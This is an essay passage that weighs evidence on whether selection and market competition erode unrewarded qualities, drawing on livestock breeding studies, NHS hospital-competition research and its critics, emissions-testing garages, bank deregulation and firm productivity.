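Norway's breeders had included fertility and health in their index for decades. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that fertility in the Norwegian Red breed stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2005 while it declined in dairy cattle worldwide. In the averages that Rauw and colleagues collected for the mid-1990s, Norwegian cows gave around 6,300 kg of milk a year and Dutch cows about 7,200 kg. Breed and feeding probably explain part of that difference, but selecting for several traits usually slows progress on any one of them.

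### Chickens, turkeys and pigs

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of the side effects of selective breeding in meat poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. The worst were in meat chickens, which breeders had selected intensely and almost entirely for body weight at a certain age. Between 1965 and 1996, the birds' growth in the Netherlands rose from 21 to 45 grams a day. In one comparison, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial strain died within 42 days, compared with 2.2% of an unselected strain from 1957. A disorder of the leg bones affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the older strain. The two strains had different ancestors, which may explain part of these gaps, but probably not all.

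Some traits held up or improved while others got worse. Heavy chickens produced weaker antibody responses, but some other parts of their immune systems worked about as well as before. Pigs with genes for fast growth had weaker legs but also tended to reach puberty earlier and have heavier piglets. Dairy cattle with genes for high milk yield generally had more mastitis and leg problems but fewer ovarian cysts. Results for the same trait often conflicted between studies.

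Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, so their review can't show what share of all traits got worse, and they say that favourable side effects probably exist too. Their comparison between species is more informative. Side effects were clearest in chickens, where selection was strongest and the goal narrowest. They were less consistent in pigs and cattle, which breeders had selected less intensely, for more traits and over fewer generations. This is what Sacrifice predicts, although the species also differ in many other ways.

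The timing in cattle also fits. Rauw and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that data from before 1970 showed little or no link between high yield and poor fertility, while studies after 1975 reported a link more often. If cows at first had energy to spare, yield could rise for years before other traits suffered, as in the flour example that started with slack.

### Selecting hens by the cage

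Laying hens share cages, but a hen's egg count doesn't measure how she treats the other hens. The US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service describes a commercial line in which more than 20 years of breeding significantly raised egg production. Deaths from aggression and cannibalism also rose about tenfold among birds with untrimmed beaks.

In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir selected hens by family rather than individually (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family. A hen that killed her sisters therefore lowered her family's chance of breeding.

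| Over one year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Most of the extra eggs came from longer lives, and the rest came from faster laying. At the old laying rate, hens that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs each.

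Muir kept the unselected control hens one to a cage, where 9.1% died in a year. By generation 6, the group-selected hens in shared cages were dying at about the same rate, but this comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by then. Some of the gain could therefore come from better conditions in later years. The Agricultural Research Service reports a closer comparison, in which gentler birds from this kind of breeding laid more eggs than both a control line and the commercial line under the same conditions.

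Producing more eggs therefore did not require high mortality. Like Alexander's foxes, hens that gain by harming their neighbours can win every individual contest while the group produces less. Muir also didn't have to list the values he wanted to protect, because once the cage became the unit of selection, anything one hen did to another counted if it affected the result. A hen's frustration at living in a cage still didn't count unless it reduced egg production or survival.

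### Which traits reached a floor

Natural mating in turkeys is the clearest example of a trait at its floor. Rauw and colleagues report that selection for weight produced males so heavy that they injured the hens and could no longer mate naturally. In most species this would have stopped the selection, because the heaviest animals would have left no young, but turkey breeders switched to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight. The ability to mate was protected only as long as breeding depended on it, which supports Alexander's expectation that technology can remove such protections.

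Holstein fertility never came near zero, so the narrow claim didn't come true for it. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs* gives an average of 2.4 to 2.6 inseminations per pregnancy in the years up to 2011. A cow has to calve before she gives milk, so fertility, like cleanliness in the bakeries, is protected up to a certain level. The evidence doesn't show what that level is, because the decline showed no clear sign of levelling off by itself before breeders began selecting for more than milk.

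Selection on one trait can also reach a limit. Rauw and colleagues cite long experiments, mostly with mice, in which the selected trait eventually stopped responding. The correlated changes in other traits should then stop too, whatever level those traits have reached. When Rauw and colleagues wrote, commercial livestock had not reached such a limit.

Changing the selection criterion saved fertility, a real case of revising a proxy as conditions change. The change was possible because breeders could see the damage and farmers were paying for it in extra inseminations and lost cows. The new criterion is still a single number, an index of lifetime profit in dollars, and the council sets its weights by economic value. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits* notes that no modern dairy index is based on milk production alone. So a measure with a very short definition can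 protect several traits that milk yield left out, provided they affect profit.

Traits that cost farmers little, or that nobody records, don't have this protection. The United States had no national genetic evaluation of fertility until 2003, about forty years after fertility began to decline. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding is still developing evaluations for hoof health and mobility, although Rauw and colleagues had linked high yield to leg problems by 1998. The council acknowledges in its *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025) that inbreeding is also increasing faster than before. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021), a review of farm animals in general, concludes that selection for output often harms health and welfare, with more pronounced effects on intensive farms.

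Breeders could reverse the decline in fertility only because the genes for fertility were still there. Ma and colleagues found no case in which forty years of selection had made one genetic variant universal. Breeding could not restore art on Alexander's island in the same way, because no artists would be left.

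## What studies of real markets have found

Nobody sets the criterion in a market the way a cattle breeder can decide that only milk counts, so researchers have to find out both what sellers compete on and how hard they compete. The most informative studies follow a market through a rule change and record what happened to some unpriced attribute as competition increased. Mowshowitz's own evidence is more casual, but it explains why many sellers have room to care about other things.

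### Farmers, car dealers and their freedom

*Imperfect Competition* (Mowshowitz, 2019), the sequel to *Perfect Competition*, describes several markets that are far from the textbook model. Its main example is the farmers' market, where shoppers usually pay more than at supermarkets a few blocks away. Several things stop the stallholders from undercutting each other down to cost. Apple cider differs from batch to batch, so customers have to taste it, and they tend to return to a producer they trust. Farmers who live nearby have an advantage over distant ones, who go to a different market even if it has fewer customers. Farmers don't know how much people would pay, and they avoid experimenting with prices because they could lose goodwill. Many customers would also pay a little extra to support a local farm.

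A cheesemaker in this position can make extra sharp cheddar because they love it, even if a milder cheese would earn more. Mowshowitz finds that supermarkets have less of this freedom, though distance protects them from competition too. He saw identical packets of butter at $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three shops within a few blocks of each other.

Mowshowitz's account of car dealers also suggests that slack lets people act on their values, good or bad. Many American buyers dislike haggling so much that they knowingly pay hundreds or thousands of dollars extra to get it over with. Salespeople can exploit this, and some lie brazenly, but others are fairly honest. According to Mowshowitz, each settles on some balance between immediate profit, future profit, effort and conscience. He blames the worst behaviour on sales targets set by managers, because the pressure on customers changes with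 the time of the month. His account is second-hand, since he doesn't drive and has never bought a car.

Farmers' markets also declined even though their sellers had slack. Mowshowitz notes that most food markets used to be like this and that most are now supermarkets. Yet he thinks almost any earlier culture would have been amazed by the variety in a supermarket. So sellers in much of the trade lost the freedom the cheesemaker has, while customers got more to choose from.

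A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that Mowshowitz had listed a market's defects and presented them as virtues. Long argued that customers would gain from knowing what was in their food and being able to buy it from anywhere. In his view, Mowshowitz was praising monopoly rents, the extra income a seller earns when buyers have no equally good alternative. He said workers who earned such rents might live better than others, but at their expense. He added that people escaped the poverty of the early industrial age by producing more, without reducing competition.

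Mowshowitz agreed that the imperfections make markets less efficient, but replied that inefficiency can allow some forms of value that a sufficiently efficient market would eliminate. Long is right that customers pay for the cheesemaker's freedom with money they could spend on things they value themselves. But a farmer who treats animals gently where no customer can see it, like the baker who refuses to use sawdust, can pay for the principle only out of spare income. Whether competition does more good by lowering prices than harm by causing such losses depends on the market, and neither Long nor Mowshowitz had measured it.

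### Hospitals that competed on price and waiting time

England's hospitals provide better evidence, because governments introduced competition there twice under different rules. The National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, had an "internal market" from 1991 to 1997. Health authorities, and some family doctors with their own budgets, bought treatment from hospitals that competed for the contracts. Buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about how well patients did.

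Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, measured quality by the death rate among heart attack patients. They measured competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive, as Propper and colleagues explained in a 2003 working paper. They also used changes in policy. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. If competition affects death rates, the difference in death rates between hospitals with many neighbours and isolated ones should change with the policy.

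Hospitals facing more competition had more deaths from heart attacks and shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals under competitive pressure had cut quality where nobody measured it. The trade publication Hospital Healthcare reported that the decline more than cancelled a 7% gain from better technology. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this pattern when only part of the work is rewarded. The result is also close to what the premise Sacrifice predicts, since heart patients lost something that no buyer was paying for. Patients as a whole may not have been worse off, because shorter waits are valuable too.

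Price competition may not have caused the rise in deaths, however. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) report in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* near-uniform agreement that the internal market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change. They also cite a study in which hospitals with more competition did not charge lower prices. If the incentives were that weak, the rise in deaths is harder to explain, unless managers cared about waiting lists for reasons other than money.

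### Hospitals that competed at fixed prices

The government introduced the second experiment in stages from 2002. It set one national price for each type of treatment, so hospitals could no longer win business by charging less. It also encouraged private clinics to treat NHS patients and gave successful hospitals more independence. From January 2006, every patient who needed planned treatment, such as a new hip, could choose a hospital, and that hospital was paid for treating them. An electronic booking system showed waiting times, and a public website eventually included death and infection rates.

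Cooper and colleagues used data on 433,325 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. Because the reform covered the whole country, they had no untouched control group. They reasoned that choice would mean little where patients had only one hospital within reach, so they compared trends there with trends in areas that had several. This method, called difference-in-differences, treats any gap that opens afterwards as the reform's effect, on the assumption that the trends would otherwise have stayed parallel.

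To measure competition, they drew a circle around each family doctor's practice, wide enough to cover 95% of the trips its patients made for a given operation. They then squared each hospital's share of the operations within the circle and added the squares. The sum is 1 for a monopoly and 1/*n* for *n* hospitals with equal shares. Their index is the negative logarithm of this sum, which is 0 for one hospital, 0.69 for two equal ones and 1.39 for four.

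Before the reform, death rates fell at about the same pace everywhere, but afterwards they fell faster where competition was stronger. The table shows what the study's preferred estimates imply after adjusting for patients' age, sex, income and other illnesses.

| Equal-sized hospitals within reach | Yearly fall in death rate, 2002 to mid-2006 | Yearly fall, mid-2006 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
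| Two | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Four | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The average death rate over the whole period was about 13.8%. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented roughly 300 deaths a year. Part of the gap between areas with and without competition arose because improvement slowed where patients had a single hospital. Cooper and colleagues assume the same slowdown would have happened everywhere without competition. If something else held back isolated hospitals after 2006, their estimate overstates the effect of competition. When they let the effect differ from year to year, they found a clear extra fall in death rates only in 2007.

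In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied the same reform with a similar method and concluded that competition saved lives without raising costs. Their data covered 162 hospitals with about 68,000 discharges a year each. They found that patients in areas where competition was more feasible were less likely to die and went home sooner.

### Whether hip patients can save heart patients

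The prime minister cited the work of Cooper and colleagues in support of a bill to reform the NHS. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) replied in the Lancet with *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*. They objected mainly that the studies had no plausible mechanism linking patient choice to survival. In a later blog post, Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012) argued that nothing connects choosing a hospital for a hip operation to surviving a heart attack. They quoted Roger Boyle, the government's adviser on heart disease, as saying that "patients can't choose where to have their heart attack".

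Bloom, Cooper and colleagues replied in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)* that they had chosen heart attacks to measure quality because ambulances take these patients to the nearest suitable hospital. Using the results of hip operations instead would have mixed up cause and effect, because a good hospital attracts hip patients from far away, and this changes how competitive its area appears to be.

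They proposed better management as the explanation. A hospital that has to compete for hip patients may improve its management, and good management helps in every ward. In a survey of hospital managers that Cooper and colleagues cite, a management score one standard deviation higher went with a heart-attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower. Bloom and colleagues, who ran the survey, used electoral politics to test whether competition had improved management. Closing a hospital loses votes, so governments avoid it in closely contested constituencies. These areas therefore have more hospitals than they otherwise would, for a reason that should be unrelated to the quality of management. They found that hospitals with more rivals for this reason were better managed. This makes the explanation plausible, though the evidence doesn't follow one hospital through every step from losing a hip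 patient to saving a heart patient.

Pollock and colleagues raised several other objections:

- **Few patients chose.** Less than half of those surveyed in 2008 remembered being offered a choice, and very few used the website. Bloom and colleagues think that half is plenty, because a hospital may respond even to the threat of losing patients. They add that hospitals with fewer deaths and shorter waits did draw more patients after the reform.
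- **Treatment was improving anyway.** Doctors were increasingly reopening blocked arteries with a balloon, a procedure called angioplasty. Cooper and colleagues adjusted for angioplasty and for regional trends, and Gaynor and colleagues found a larger effect of competition after adjusting for several heart treatments.
- **The researchers dredged the data.** Anyone who runs enough analyses will find some association. Bloom and colleagues replied that 13 measures of competition had all given consistent results.
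- **Competitive areas are urban.** People there live closer to hospitals. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in trend between cities and other areas. They also found that competition among local schools, which is likewise stronger in cities, did not predict the fall in heart-attack deaths.

The replies are convincing on angioplasty, since a nationwide improvement can't explain why some areas improved more than others. They are less complete on the last two points. The 13 measures overlap, and two of them have a correlation of 0.92, so they are not 13 separate tests. The estimated difference for cities was about half as large as the main effect, and its margin of error included both zero and the whole effect. The schools comparison is therefore better evidence that the effect didn't come only from being in a city.

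Bloom and colleagues also pointed out that the critics had not objected to the study of the 1990s, which used similar data and methods but found harm. Propper worked on both that study and *Death by Market Power*, so the later result is hard to attribute to a bias in favour of markets. Anyone who accepts this kind of evidence that competition caused deaths in the 1990s has reason to take the later finding seriously.

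If both findings are right, they count against any simple link between competition and neglected attributes. Hospitals did not compete for heart patients after 2006, so heart care was still an off-axis attribute, as it had been earlier, when nobody measured it. Yet as competition grew, heart care got worse under the earlier rules and better under the later ones. This may be because cutting waiting times takes staff and money away from other patients, while attracting patients through better care improves things that every patient depends on.

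### When the fixed price is too low

Economists have a theory of how competition at fixed prices could damage quality, although Cooper and colleagues complained in a reply on an LSE blog that their critics had offered none. Suppose the health service pays £5,000 for an operation. A hospital that can do it for £4,500 gains £500 from each extra patient, so it has a reason to attract more. If good care costs £5,500, the hospital loses £500 on each extra patient. A hospital whose staff care about patients might have accepted that loss on a few local ones, but once people can come from anywhere, it has a reason to let quality slip until fewer come.

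Something like this may have happened with joint replacements. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a systematic review, describes a study by Moscelli and colleagues of planned operations after the same reform. Public hospitals with more competition had worse results and longer waits for hip and knee replacements, but there was no clear effect on heart bypasses. Moscelli and colleagues attributed the worse performance to regulated prices, which left hospitals with larger losses on joint replacements than on bypasses. The reform still appeared to reduce deaths from heart attacks and broken hips.

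This result complicates every position in the dispute. It supports the finding on heart attacks, but quality fell for the operations for which patients could choose their hospital. General improvement in management can't be the whole explanation if hip replacements got worse in the same hospitals. For bypass surgery, by contrast, *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, by Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, reports that the reform saved patients' lives.

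American studies have also had mixed results. According to *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality*, one found higher death rates among older heart patients where hospitals had less competition, especially in the 1990s. Another, covering one state, found that competition for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, raised deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia, while competition for patients of certain private insurers reduced them. Cooper and colleagues note that the harm may have occurred because Medicare paid the state's hospitals too little for treating heart attacks. *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality* reports that most of the well-designed studies find that competition improves patients' outcomes.

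### What customers want from a garage

Competition for patients has at least some chance of improving care because patients want to survive, but customers of an emissions test usually want a certificate. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Private garages carry out these tests for the government, which limits what they can charge, so they have little room to compete on price but can compete by being lenient. This is illegal and leaves dirty cars on the road.

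Garages with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. Newly opened garages seem to have used leniency to win business. Because the comparison is between more and less crowded areas, and not before and after a sudden change in the number of competitors, other differences between the areas could explain some of the gap in pass rates. But the loss of customers after a failed test is consistent with drivers shopping around for a pass.

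Here competition helped the buyer at the expense of everyone who breathes the air. Clean air was not part of what the garages sold, so the premise Omission holds, and Sacrifice holds to a degree. This doesn't show that honest testing fell to its lowest possible level, since garages with many competitors still failed some cars. Inspectors can punish fraud, and some mechanics presumably dislike it.

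The hospital and garage studies both examined markets with regulated prices, but they found opposite results because the customers wanted different things. If regulation prevents sellers from competing on price, they will compete on whatever else attracts buyers. Whether this improves quality depends on whether buyers benefit from it.

### A prejudice that lost its funding

Some things people value are better lost. An employer who pays extra to hire and promote men, for example, is using slack to indulge a prejudice. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1950s that competition should make this harder, since less prejudiced rivals can hire equally good women for less.

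For decades, American state laws limited how far banks could expand, which protected many of them from competitors. States removed these limits at different times, mostly from the 1970s onwards, so researchers could compare pay before and after. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after the limits were removed, and women's by only 3%. Women's share of managerial jobs also increased. Black and Strahan concluded that the protected banks had been sharing their extra profits with employees, mainly with men.

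Suppose a man in a protected bank earned $100 a day and a woman $70. After these changes he would earn $88 and she about $68, so her pay would rise from 70% of his to 77%. Competition removed extra pay that had gone mostly to men, so the gap narrowed even though women's pay also fell slightly. Some of that money may have gone to bank customers, for instance through cheaper loans, but the wage figures don't measure that.

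Under the narrow claim, an employer's taste for male colleagues is an off-axis attribute, and competition reduced it along with the wages. The claim applies to vices as well as virtues. A defender of the broad claim therefore has to show that the good things competition removes outweigh both the goods it produces and the evils it removes. This also complicates Long's dispute with Mowshowitz, because rent can let a farmer be kind to animals or an employer be unfair to women. Nobody can judge such rents in general without knowing what people do with them.

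### How inefficient a surviving firm can be

Firms that make the same thing differ widely in efficiency. If markets selected firms as strictly as the textbook model assumes, they would be about equally efficient, because the less efficient ones would have closed. Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant more productive than 90% of the industry makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one more productive than only 10%. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) describes newer US government statistics that confirm large differences between American businesses in the same industry.

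On the street of bakeries, a baker who made ten loaves an hour could break even at €1.75 by working eight hours a day, while one who made twenty would need only four. As long as the slower baker stays open at that price, the faster one has four extra hours a day for rest, art or a cleaner kitchen. Gaps of this size between real firms are evidence that many owners, managers or workers have slack, though the gain may instead go to a landlord or lender.

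Productivity figures can mislead because economists usually measure a plant's output by its revenue, so a firm that charges more for a better product, or merely has loyal customers, looks more productive. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem by studying products for which they had physical quantities, such as bread, sugar and concrete. Physical productivity varied at least as much as the revenue-based measure. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, so a popular plant can last despite high costs.

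Some of these productivity gaps are temporary. Syverson reports that a typical plant keeps 60 to 80% of its productivity advantage from one year to the next. At that rate, 8 to 33% of the advantage remains after five years. Some inefficient plants may be having a bad year that they can survive on reserves. Selection is weak in the short run, but less productive plants are still more likely to close.

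Stronger competition also makes selection stricter. Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, studied American plants that make ready-mixed concrete. Trucks can't carry wet concrete far before it sets, so each plant competes only with others nearby. Where construction is dense, builders have more plants to choose from. Productivity in those places was higher on average and varied less, mainly because fewer very inefficient plants survived. This supports a moderate form of the premise Pressure. More competition eliminates more waste, but even industries with many firms are far from eliminating every spare hour.

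### From more competition to perfect competition

No study can observe perfect competition, because no market meets all its conditions. Researchers can compare areas that have two hospitals with areas that have four, or banks protected from competition with banks exposed to it, and estimate the effect of a little more competition. The claim that competition destroys all value is about perfect competition, and these estimates don't show what happens there. Given Goldilocks' law, the benefits for heart patients are compatible with Mowshowitz's claim, and the harm done by lenient garages doesn't confirm it.

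Real markets also benefit from protections that they didn't create. Doctors have a professional code, mechanics can go to prison for fraud, and most bank employees have family ties that aren't commercial. Studies of real markets can show how well such protections hold up under competitive pressure, but not what would happen in Mowshowitz's wholly competitive world, which has none.

Simple extrapolation from the hospital study fails badly. On the index that Cooper and colleagues used, a monopoly scores 0, and the score rises without limit as competition approaches perfect competition. A market with a hundred equal hospitals in reach of every patient would score 4.6. If the estimated effect stayed the same up to that score, the death rate from heart attacks would fall by about 3 percentage points a year and reach zero in roughly four years.
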